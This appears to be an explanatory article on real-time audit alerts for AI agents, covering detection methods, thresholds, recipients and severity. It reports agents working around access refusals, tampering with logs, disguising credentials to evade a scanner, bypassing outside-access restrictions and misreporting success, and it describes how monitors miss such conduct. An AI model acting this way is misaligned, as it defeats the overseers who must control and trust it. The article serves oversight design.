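# Audit alerts for autonomous AI systems: detecting governance violations in real time and deciding who is told

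## What an audit alert is

An audit alert is a message telling a named recipient that an AI agent may have committed a governance violation and that a decision is needed. Monitoring software sends it while the agent is working or soon afterwards. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a company database, with little human direction between steps. A governance violation is an action that breaks a law, an organisation's policy or the limits of the agent's authority. "Audit" more often means an examination of past records, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as separate practices. Audit alerts use monitoring to check whether the agent stayed within the rules, as an auditor would.

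Suppose an office manager asks an agent to draft next year's departmental budget. The agent tries to open the payroll file but gets an "access denied" error, because the company has not given it permission to read individual salaries. It then searches the shared drive, finds a backup copy in a folder that somebody forgot to lock, and opens it. The agent delivers the budget on time, with accurate salaries in it.

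Although this case is invented, the pattern is real. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat a refusal followed by another attempt as a red flag. He was commenting on one of the 2026 incidents in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

### Log, approval request, alert and incident report

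The file server in the payroll case will probably log both the refusal and the opening of the backup copy. Each log entry records what happened, when, and under which account. Nobody has to read the entries, and someone who did might see nothing wrong. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* points out that an agent works with a real employee or system login, so its actions look to security tools like an authorised user doing an authorised task. The agent's own summary may not help either. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says that an agent that has deleted data or bypassed a control will sometimes report that the task went fine.

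An approval request comes before the action. The agent, or the software around it, asks a person whether it may open the backup copy, and then waits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines its "escalate" operation in just this way: the system suspends the agent, routes the decision to a higher authority, and resumes only when that authority answers. (In ordinary use, escalation also covers a person passing an alert to somebody more senior.)

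With an audit alert, the agent usually doesn't wait for an answer. A monitor detects the refusal and the second route, and sends the company's security desk a message that identifies the run (the agent's complete sequence of steps on this one task), describes the two steps and asks whether to stop the run. If nobody answers, the agent keeps working, whereas an unanswered approval request would keep it from reading the payroll data. Some systems combine the two approaches by pausing the agent automatically when a serious alert goes out, and a person then has to decide whether the work may continue. Either way, the alert has to reach somebody who can act on it, and a message that gives its reader nothing to decide is closer to a log entry. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the aim of the company's own monitoring as allowing responders to intervene before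 incidents escalate.

An incident report is an account written for an authority or the public after at least some of the facts have been established. If the company found that the budget sent to thirty managers contained individual salaries, it might have to tell a data protection authority what happened, whom it affected and what the company had done since. An alert goes out while the facts are still uncertain, and many alerts will never lead to a report because the suspicion turns out to be wrong. A report can also follow when no monitor raised an alert, for example because a manager noticed the salaries in the budget.

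Organisations differ in which of these they rely on. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, reported by PYMNTS, 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, 38% said they wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% said they only log it. These answers are self-reported and cover 73% of the sample, and they give no figure for alerts. They suggest that, for roughly a quarter of respondents, a violation produces a record that no one has to look at.

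### From event to outside notice

The payroll case shows the parts of an alert system, which form a chain. The *event* is the opening of the backup copy after the refusal. Something must make a *record* of both steps. *Detection* is the monitor's assessment of that record. The order of the steps matters because opening a backup file is unremarkable in itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds this into its formal definition of a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the path of actions so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the next action would violate the policy. The same file access can therefore receive different scores in different runs.

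A *threshold* determines whether such a score triggers an alert. Some rules need no score. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) separates "hard" controls, such as mandatory escalation of any payment above a set amount, from "soft" ones, which produce an advisory signal for the system to consider along with the context. The alert then goes to a *recipient*, whose *response* may be to dismiss it, question the user, withdraw the agent's access or stop the run. The framework would also have the system record the human decision, including each approval, rejection and reason for intervening. *Outside notice* follows if the violation concerns a regulator, an affected person or the public. *Testing* applies to all the other stages, because a month without alerts may mean either that the system is working or that it has failed.

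An audit alert works only if recording, detection, delivery and response all work. If each worked nine times in ten, and their failures were independent, the whole sequence would succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, has described failures at several of these stages in a simple monitor of its own. According to The Indian Express, METR found that an action might evade detection in the narrow sense, but might also fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer.

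### What "real time" can mean

People use "real time" for at least three arrangements, and they offer quite different protection.

The strictest arrangement checks each action before it executes. In METR's monitor, one AI system reviews each action that another proposes. If the reviewing system judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the evaluation and sends the action to a person. In the payroll case, the backup copy would stay closed. However, every action has to wait for a check, including the harmless ones.

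Other systems check during the run, after individual actions but before the task ends. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that, for OpenAI's most sensitive internal work, an AI reviewer examines the agent's activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Such a check might catch the payroll agent after it has opened the file but before it sends the budget.

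In the loosest arrangement, the review happens minutes or hours after the run has ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI system that reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers. By the time such an alert arrives, thirty managers may already have the salaries. The alert can still limit the damage, such as by prompting someone to recall the document, and it can stop the next run from doing the same.

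A single figure for alert speed can be misleading because the delay has several parts. NDTV Profit reports that high-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, but that time is measured from the initial alert, not from the agent's action. With checks 30 minutes apart, a violation that occurs just after one check could be about 45 minutes old when a person hears of it, and that person then needs more time to understand it.

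### Counting right and wrong alerts

Any monitor will miss some violations and raise some alerts about harmless work. Suppose a company's agents complete 200 runs in a week, and a later examination of every run finds violations in 10.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run with a violation | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless run | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Four measures come from these cells:

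- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real violations that produce an alert: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that produce an alert: 19 of 190, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that report a real violation: 8 of 27, or about 30%.
- The base rate is the share of all runs that contain a violation: 10 of 200, or 5%.

It is easy to confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. In the table the first is 10% and the second is about 70%. The gap arises because harmless runs are so much more common than violations, and it widens as violations become rarer. If the same 10 violations occurred among 2,000 runs, a monitor with unchanged recall and an unchanged false-positive rate would raise 8 true alerts and 199 false ones, and precision would fall to about 4%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f*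 and base rate *b*:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The monitor in the table classifies 179 of the 200 runs correctly (89.5%), while a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 190 correctly (95%) but miss all 10 runs with violations.

These definitions count runs, but many monitors examine single actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alert in about 63% of harmless runs of 100 actions. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per action or per run. Recall also depends on the count that is hardest to obtain, the 2 violations without an alert, because these are found only if somebody examines runs that raised no alert.

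### Recipients and principals

An alert about the payroll agent could go to any of several people or bodies:

- the user, here the office manager, who set the task and knows what it was meant to involve;
- staff of the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, who can withdraw access or stop the run;
- the developer, the company that built the underlying AI model, which may find the same behaviour among its other customers;
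- a regulator, which enforces the law that the agent may have broken;
- affected outsiders, such as people whose data the agent read or the owner of a website that it entered without permission;
- the public, which may need a warning when a danger extends beyond the people whom anyone can identify.

Receiving alerts would be a considerable change for regulators. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, that existing mechanisms provide only intermittent oversight and do not equip regulators to oversee agents effectively or to intervene in their actions when necessary.

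In law and economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts, so it is a mistake to call all these parties "principals", as discussions of agents often do. The payroll agent's principals are the office manager and the company. A data protection authority and the employees whose salaries the agent read may have a strong claim to hear about it, but they are not its principals. The developer is a principal when it runs agents on its own research, but not normally when an agent works for a customer. The distinction matters because a principal can ordinarily change the agent's instructions or end its task, while other recipients usually have to persuade or compel somebody else to do so.

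### Where the idea came from

Long before AI agents, engineers installed horns and coloured lights in the control rooms of chemical plants and power stations to tell operators that a process was about to pass a design limit or had already done so. Panel space and wiring limited the number of alarms, and adding one often meant removing another. Digital control systems removed that constraint from the mid-1980s. Adding an alarm now took a few keystrokes, so engineers put alarms on nearly everything, and by 1990 industrial users had formed a task force to deal with the result. Hospitals had a similar experience with bedside monitors, and both fields encountered alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows from too many alerts. Most of these alarms compare one measurement, such as a pressure or a heart rate, with a fixed limit. The payroll agent crossed no numerical limit, so a monitor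 for agents has to judge conduct against a rule.

Proposals for monitors of that kind appeared soon after language models began to use tools. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divided responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and suggested seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. One was to require the user's approval for important actions, though the paper warned that users who must approve many decisions will consider each one less carefully. A lighter measure was to give the user a ledger of the agent's actions, provided that actions reviewed only afterwards were easier to reverse. The paper also proposed a second, "monitoring" AI system, because users would not have time to read such ledgers. It would read the first system's reasoning and actions and check them against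 the user's goals. Either the deployer or the user could set it up.

Shavit and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks of automated monitoring. Using the same model as both agent and monitor might double the computing cost or worse, while a smaller, cheaper monitor might miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Storing session data would create privacy risks. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could hijack the agent and then, when the monitor read the same text, hijack the monitor too, so that no one would learn of the harm. They also left open how third parties should tell a user that an agent is causing harm.

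*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways to give society the information it needs about AI agents: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring to flag and possibly block problematic behaviour, and activity logs for investigating incidents afterwards. The paper deliberately separates monitoring from logging. A messaging service can automatically delete a harmful message without keeping anyone's chat history, and a deployer could similarly monitor an agent for a customer who does not want confidential data stored. Without logs, a reviewer who wants to check an alert later presumably has less evidence.

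The two papers also differ over who should monitor agents. A monitor that checks an agent against its user's goals will not flag a violation that the user wants. Shavit and colleagues addressed that problem mainly through other measures, such as tracing an agent's actions back to its user. Chan and colleagues assigned monitoring to deployers and to the providers of the tools and services that agents use. A deployer that flagged a problem could intervene and potentially inform the authorities, and the user might be able to request human review of the intervention. If an agent was acquiring unusual influence, for instance through very large transactions, they suggested pausing it until the deployer had verified the user's explicit approval, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. They also wanted monitors to combine information from several agents, because problems such as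 price collusion may not be visible in any one agent's behavior.

Neither paper set thresholds or response times, and Chan and colleagues expressly left the details of automation and human review to other work. They considered monitoring likely to work best for clear rules, such as those that forbid certain activities, limit tools and permissions, prevent leaks of sensitive information or cap use, because a monitor must decide at once and can find only problems that are recognisable at the time. The payroll case suits monitoring only because the company had already decided that the agent should not see individual salaries. Arora made the same point to The Indian Express about the monitoring systems of 2026. He suggested that many will be checking agents against an unwritten sense of good behaviour because their owners never specified what the agents may do.

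## Which events should trigger an alert

An alert is worth sending when an agent's conduct matches a condition set in advance and a person has to decide how to respond. In the payroll case, that condition comes from the company's decision about salaries. Arora calls the point at which an agent exceeds its authority the "delegated-autonomy boundary". The Indian Express reports his view that a monitor can be no better than the boundary it checks.

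Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, acknowledge the same limit in their central policy engine for companies that run many agents: it cannot enforce a requirement that no policy expresses. The engine refuses any action that no rule allows, which covers some omissions. An alert system that flagged all such actions would catch more unexpected ones, but it would also send an alert for every harmless action that the policy's writers forgot to mention.

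### Turning a policy sentence into a condition

"Agents preparing budgets must not use individual salaries" is clear enough for an employee, but software cannot test it as it stands. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes giving each agent a machine-readable file of its rules. Every rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or require escalation. An alert rule also needs a severity and a recipient. For the payroll case it might look like this:

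| Part | Payroll rule |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any agent working on a budget |
| Action | Open, copy or send |
| Resource | Any file containing individual salaries, wherever it is stored |
| Condition and threshold | One successful access, or a second attempt after a refusal |
| Effect | Alert; the run continues until someone stops it |
| Severity | 3 out of 5, on the scale at the end of this section |
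| Recipient | The company's security desk |

The resource line matters most here. A rule that gave only the payroll file's location would have missed the backup copy.

Numerical limits are easier to translate. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a 2026 paper on in-car assistants, uses the example of a rule that any window more than 20% open must be closed when the air conditioning is switched on. A language model converts the rule into four parts: a tool that reads the window positions, a comparison, the number 20, and the action required for each window over the limit. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the first two exceed the limit, and the system shows the reading (25 > 20) as evidence. An alert can include evidence in the same form. Raghav and colleagues also specify who is told in one example, where a purchase order for 1.5 million exceeds a limit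 of 1 million, so the engine suspends the agent and refers the decision to the finance director.

Translating a written policy into formal rules can introduce errors that no one notices. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two tests for a translated policy. Coverage means that the formal rules represent every relevant requirement, and faithfulness means that the original text justifies every rule. A payroll rule limited to one file location would be faithful but would fail on coverage. To check faithfulness, a model that has not seen the original sentence describes the formal rule in plain English, and the system compares that description with the original. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), each rule carries an identifier for its source sentence, and a person reviews doubtful rules before the policy takes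 effect. When an alert arrives, the reviewer could use the identifier to look up the policy sentence that the agent may have violated.

### Events visible in a single action

The clearest reason for an alert is an agent exceeding its authority. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for governing agents, gives the example of a flight-scheduling agent that tries to order computers. The attempted purchase and the agent's assigned role are enough to show the violation.

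Access rights do not always separate violations from acceptable actions so clearly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and used internally. In one case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without good reason, began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. A rule based only on access rights would have flagged the attempts on other employees' machines but might have missed the logins to the user's own.

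A monitor needs the approval records as well as the agent's actions to detect that a required approval is missing. In Mavračić's bank example, a payments agent can send up to 2,000 on its own if the identity and risk checks pass and the payee is not new. A first payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee requires escalation, as does any payment with a risk score of at least 0.70. An override without two people's approval is an automatic failure, whatever the amount.

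How hard it is to detect a disclosure of sensitive data depends on the data. Passwords and access keys often have a recognisable format, and Raghav and colleagues include a scanner that can report such strings or replace them before the text goes any further. Salaries have no special format, so the budget rule would have to identify them by the file they came from. The rule should treat opening that file and sending its contents to thirty managers as separate events, because sending them does much more damage.

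### Events visible only across steps or agents

Arora named four kinds of conduct to The Indian Express that he thinks today's monitors tend to overlook:

- slow persistence, with no single attempt striking enough to set off an alarm;
- coordination that shows up only when someone looks at a whole group of agents;
- an agent's edits to its own activity logs;
- the use of an authorised tool for a purpose that nobody intended.

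An example of the last kind involves OpenAI's long-running model. When many processes were stuck, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. Ending a stuck process is routine maintenance, but this command would have ended healthy ones too. It timed out before taking effect.

Persistent agents often respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same thing. In the incident Arora was commenting on, an OpenAI agent was assigned to compile public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website refused it access by one route, it tried another. A useful alert condition has to distinguish this from ordinary retries. Repeating a request after a network error is harmless, and so is asking a person for permission, whereas the payroll agent looked for the forbidden data elsewhere.

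Raghav and colleagues propose a persistence rule that requires human approval when an agent has failed more than 12 times in a row, used more than 2 million tokens (small units of text) in its reasoning, and probed outside its scope at least once. All three conditions must be met. The rule might catch an agent that spends hours trying to get past a barrier, but it would miss the payroll agent, which was refused once and then worked around the refusal.

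Permissions can also grow step by step. Suppose an agent that arranges meetings starts with access to a calendar. Someone adds the mailbox so it can read invitations, and later the shared drive so it can attach papers. Each grant has a sensible reason, yet nobody has decided that a meeting scheduler should be able to read the whole drive. The monitor therefore has to compare the agent's current permissions with those approved for its original task. It might send an alert when the two differ by more than a set amount, or when a review date passes.

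Unplanned communication requires a view of several agents at once. Raghav and colleagues treat any place where one agent can write and another can read as a possible communication channel, including a cache or a shared dataset. Their example rule applies when an agent writes to such a store and three conditions hold:

1. More than 5 distinct users or agents have written to the store in the past 24 hours.
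2. One of them has read what another wrote.
3. The store's declared purpose is not collaboration.

The engine then suspends the write and asks a named security officer to approve it. Every write may be permissible, and any one agent's run might show only files being saved and opened, so the pattern becomes reportable only when a sixth agent writes. The numbers are illustrative, and Raghav and colleagues propose the rule as an extension that their benchmark did not test. The rule could miss five agents using a hidden channel indefinitely, because they would not meet the first condition. It would also flag six agents passing work down an ordinary production line if nobody had declared the store's purpose, because they would meet all three conditions.

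### Tampering, silence and misuse

Some events should trigger an alert because they weaken the alert system itself. According to The Indian Express, the investigation into the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that about one in five of the agents involved had tried to tamper with their activity logs. An attempt to change a log should trigger an alert even if it fails and the agent has done nothing else wrong. Raghav and colleagues recommend using logs that accept new entries but reveal any alteration, and storing them where the agents cannot reach them.

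Missing records are harder to notice. Raghav and colleagues point out that if an action never passes through the policy engine, no decision is made and the default refusal does not apply. They recommend listing every path by which an agent could affect something outside its boundary and classing each as monitored, blocked or an accepted risk. During operation, a separate check could compare the active runs with those from which the monitor has recently received records. An active run with no recent records should trigger an alert about the monitor, whatever the agent is doing.

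The user may also direct the violation. Scale AI, which tests other companies' agents before release, has its testers play users who push an agent towards access it should not have or a loan on illegal terms. IT Brew reports that in a recent project for a professional services firm, the testers got agents to break their rules 68% of the time during a task with several exchanges. Because the testers were trying to cause violations, this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users do so. The user already knows about a violation of this kind, so the alert rule needs to name another recipient.

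### A worked example: medical intake

Mavračić's most detailed example for health care governs an assistant that takes a patient's symptoms and suggests how urgently the patient needs attention. The assistant may not diagnose or prescribe. Its rules file contains five detectors:

| Detector | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | Confidence score below 0.8 |
| Missing vital signs | Any reading missing |
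| Bias drift | Bias measure of 0.1 or more |
| Red flag | Any red-flag symptom |
| Intake timeout | More than 300 seconds |

Three events count as automatic failures: issuing a diagnosis, issuing a prescription, and assessing a patient without vital sign readings. Any of them triggers the plan for withdrawing the system or its latest change. Only these three are clearly governance violations. When a reading is missing, the assistant should hand the case to a clinician, so the message is closer to an approval request. It is a violation only if the assistant makes a recommendation anyway.

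The file also sets two targets, each measured over 30 days. Clinicians should judge 90% of escalations warranted (a precision of 0.9), and the median time for a clinician to receive and review a case should be 15 minutes. Mavračić chose these design values, and no clinic has shown that it can meet them. The precision target does not count patients whom the assistant should have escalated but didn't, and half the cases could take far longer than 15 minutes without affecting the median.

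Despite their exact cut-offs, the published rules can conflict for some patients and miss others. One rule allows a routine recommendation if the vital signs are present, the risk level is below 0.6, confidence is at least 0.8 and there is no red flag. Another requires escalation for a red flag, low confidence, a missing reading, or chest pain in a patient aged 65 or over. A 70-year-old with chest pain could meet the conditions of both rules, and a 40-year-old with a risk level of 0.7, complete readings, high confidence and no red flag would meet neither. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so the full file may deal with both patients. Anyone writing such a file could find these cases by testing it on invented patients before using it on real ones.

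### Hard cases

*interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking a model's work while it reasons, gives "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples of instructions that are difficult to verify. One remedy is to replace "soon" with a number, as the 300-second intake timeout does. Where a number won't work, examples can help. Patrick Oathout, who leads Scale's testing team, told IT Brew that each project starts with a written list of harms, usually in about 15 categories, with safe, bad and borderline examples for each. Even so, success on a test with clearly worded rules may not carry over to a company's own handbook. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built around ambiguous retail policies, criticises earlier benchmarks for using short, cleanly worded rules that lack the ambiguity of real ones. When a rule has two reasonable readings, the alert should probably go to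 the rule's owner as a question about what the rule means.

Rules can also conflict. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix, a company that makes monitoring software, described to IT Brew an agent that must answer the user but must not access personal data, when the answer depends on that data. He recommends writing down each rule's reason and priority. In Raghav and colleagues' system, the engine compares the rules' priorities first. If these are equal, a denial overrides a requirement for approval, which overrides permission. That order would require escalation for the 70-year-old with chest pain.

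The conflict may be between instructions outside the policy. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access before publishing the results. A policy could have resolved the conflict by ranking the user's instructions above any that the agent finds in a document. An alert when the two sets of instructions diverged would have reached someone up to an hour before publication.

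A series of actions can produce an outcome that nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI drew this conclusion from another case, in which a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's first attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. Rules can name some dangerous combinations in advance, such as reading salary data and then sending a file outside the company during the same run. Such rules must express order and time, but *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which converts policy documents into rules, acknowledges that a compact rule language may not capture timing constraints. No list of combinations will be complete either, which is one reason to use monitors that assess the whole run.

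In authorised security testing, the company has asked for conduct that would normally be alarming. Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an outside attacker and an internal agent pushing against its limits may behave much alike. He advises checking whether the access makes sense for the agent's role and what happened before and after it. For a planned test, the company can also write an exception that names the accounts, targets and dates. Mavračić's format requires every exception to have an approver, a justification and an expiry date. Alerts should continue for everything except the listed targets. The monitor should stay on during tests, because the Hugging Face breach involved agents that OpenAI was testing.

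### Grading severity

Recipients can use an alert's severity grade to judge how urgently to respond. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a four-level scale from a United States military safety standard and ties each level to a response. The worst failures halt automated processing, the next require human review before anyone relies on the result, and the rest call for periodic sampling or can wait. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether they are reversible, whether they reach beyond the user's own files and accounts, and whether they give somebody new powers. Alerts also need to show how fast a harm is growing, because one that doubles every ten minutes needs a response before the morning shift.

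A single score can combine how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, and how soon it could grow. The score starts at 1 if the effects stay within the user's own work, 2 if they reach other people's data, money or systems, and 3 if they could injure someone, cause a major loss or disable oversight. It rises by 1 if nobody can restore the earlier state, and by another 1 if the harm is likely to grow before a reviewer would normally respond.

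| Event | Harm | Irreversible | Fast | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent overwrites a draft that has saved versions | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flight scheduler orders computers; the order can still be cancelled | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Payroll agent opens the backup copy; the budget has not gone out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Thirty managers receive the salaries and can forward them | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent deletes the only copy of its log and keeps working | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

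A company might review a sample of events that score 1, review all those that score 2 within a working day, notify someone immediately at 3, and both notify someone and pause the run at 4 or 5. The weights are an untested starting point, and a hospital would want different ones from a travel agency.

The harm score should reflect what could plausibly have happened as well as what did. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its criteria on ten incidents, including a security flaw in a platform for agents. The flaw scored only 2 to 3 for the harm it caused but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. When OpenAI's model ran its command to end every process, the command timed out and did no damage. OpenAI rated that incident low in severity, which may be right for one machine with replaceable work on it. The same command on a hospital's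 server would deserve a much higher rating, even if it timed out there too.

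## How violations are detected while an agent runs

A monitor can check for violations in several ways, and each way misses different ones. The main methods are:

| Method | Input | Processing | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A proposed tool call, often with the steps before it | Tests it against written conditions | Allow, block or alert, with the rule concerned | Misses whatever nobody wrote a rule for |
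| Statistical comparison | Counts of recent actions | Measures their distance from the usual pattern | A drift score | Misses violations that look ordinary; flags harmless change |
| AI model reading the run | The record of the run and the policy | Judges the conduct in plain language | A decision with reasons | Misreads long or ambiguous runs |
| Analysis across runs | Records from many agents | Links runs through shared files, accounts or messages | An alert about a group | Misses links that no record shows |
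| Agent's own report | The agent's intended action and the rules | The agent judges itself | An escalation or admission | Fails whenever the agent's judgement fails |

### Fixed rules on tool calls

A tool call is an agent's request to a piece of software, for example to open a file or make a payment. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools. It holds each call, computes the state the system would be in if the call went ahead, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor cancels the call and sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can recover without help. As the payroll case shows, that recovery also needs to be monitored.

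Such checks can be cheap. Kaptein and colleagues test some policies only once, when a company registers an agent. At that point the system rejects an agent that nobody has documented, or whose definition has changed. For the rest, the monitor keeps a short running summary of the facts that the policies need, such as whether the agent has read salary data, so it never has to reread the whole run. It combines the violation probabilities from the separate policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, into one score:

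$$v = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Three policies that each give 10% produce a score of about 27%. The formula treats the policies as independent, so the score will be too high when several rules react to the same fact.

Rules can also cover the order of events. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for governing agents at run time, turns each such rule into a finite-state machine, a small program that moves between a few states as events occur. In the paper's example, a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the transfer; if not, it can report a violation. Wang and colleagues claim that late-arriving records may cause missed violations but never false ones. That seems too strong for this rule, because if the manager approves in time but the record arrives too late, the machine can report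 a false violation.

Such rules can catch some of the runs that break policy even though every step complies, which are the subject of *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), but they can be laborious to maintain. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, discusses an earlier tool called LivePlan, which assigns each action to a phase of the work and flags skipped phases and loops. LivePlan is fast and precise, but it cannot detect faulty reasoning, and someone has to adjust the assignments for each new agent.

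The best evidence for fixed rules comes from real runs. *VIGIL* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 152 labelled runs and 216 executions of "skills" (packaged instructions for particular tasks) published by NVIDIA, Anthropic and others. It reports 95.8% recall and 89.6% precision. The monitor found 34 confirmed violations, including a defect in an NVIDIA specification that its maintainer acknowledged. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary work if violations were rarer there than in the test.

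MI9's results look better but are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.81% across 1,033 scenarios, of which 362 were harmless. Language models wrote all the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. Only 9 scenarios involved privilege escalation, where an agent gains powers it should not have, although this is one of the main risks MI9 is meant to address. Another 111 involved data poisoning, even though harms from training data are outside the paper's scope.

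Wang and colleagues also calculate their "false positive rate" of 0.0121% by dividing false alarms by all detections, rather than by harmless runs as is usual. The number would fit an average over the 1,033 scenarios if one scenario had one false detection out of eight and the rest had none. If so, the test produced almost no false alarms, which may reflect how clean generated logs are. Wang and colleagues could have calculated the usual rate from the 362 harmless scenarios, but the paper doesn't give one.

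### Comparison with past behaviour

A statistical monitor needs no rule against a particular action. It learns how an agent usually behaves and measures how far recent behaviour has moved. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, use a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_k p(k)\log_2\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$$

Here *q(k)* is the usual share of action type *k*, and *p(k)* is its share in a recent window. In one of the paper's examples, about 69% of a bank agent's actions are balance checks, 20% are transfers and 11% are account changes. If the mix changed to 50%, 40% and 10%, the score would be about 0.15 bits, above the example's threshold of 0.085. To set thresholds, the paper's system simulates 5,000 windows of normal behaviour and picks a score that very few of them exceed.

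In the same example, the method misses an attacker who has the agent attempt five transfers of $4,800 to one recipient, each just under the $5,000 threshold for a second approval. After four transfers the drift score is only 0.0018 bits, because transfers are a normal part of this agent's work. A sequence rule stops the fifth transfer. A drift monitor would probably miss the payroll agent too, since opening one extra file hardly changes its overall mix of actions.

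A new agent has no past behaviour to compare against, and an established agent's behaviour may change for good reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline for each goal, so that a new assignment is not automatically flagged as drift. They treat drift as a reason to watch an agent more closely, which seems right because a change in behaviour is not necessarily a violation.

Marín and Chaudhary also argue for tracking trends continuously. In their second example, an agent processes 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At first it blocks 12% of applications from every group, but the rate for the minority group climbs steadily to 38%. Continuous tracking triggers an intervention at application 300, when the gap in blocking rates is 15.6 percentage points. A reactive test, which waits for statistical significance, would respond at about application 408.

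Marín and Chaudhary calculated this sequence from assumed rates. No agent processed the applications, and they state that they offer no empirical evaluation. The 108-application lead also depends on how they set up the comparison. They don't give the size of the gap that triggers the earlier intervention, and a higher trigger would shorten the lead. The tracker uses the current gap, whereas the significance test uses the average gap since the start, which grows half as fast. Their bias alert requires a gap above 25 points as well as significance, so it would not have fired at application 408.

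Acting earlier also raises more false alarms, because the evidence is weaker. At application 300, the significance test gives a p-value of 0.15, so chance could easily explain the gap. The framework's main forecast did badly in this example. It predicted a failure 1,219 operations away because good scores elsewhere offset the worsening fairness score. A simple limit on the gap triggered the intervention instead.

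### An AI model that reads the run

A language model can read the record of a run as a person would and recognise misconduct that no rule describes. It also doesn't need a new set of assignments for every agent. But its judgement is weak, especially over long records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes errors that AI agents made when reading other agents' transcripts. The investigators studied the attack on Hugging Face after it had ended, but live monitors also have to read what agents have done. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and delegated most of the reading to AI agents. One of these overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When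 an agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human team could have covered so much material in the six days available. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, including for analysis of the agents' messages to one another. That comes to about $300 per transcript, which is more than a company could spend on every run.

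### A two-stage monitor at Snowflake

Snowflake, a data-platform company, limits the cost of monitoring by giving most runs an inexpensive check and reading only a few closely. Its system, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection, looks for agents that go beyond a legitimate task and for users who direct agents towards harm. The company uses it internally and plans to offer it to customers.

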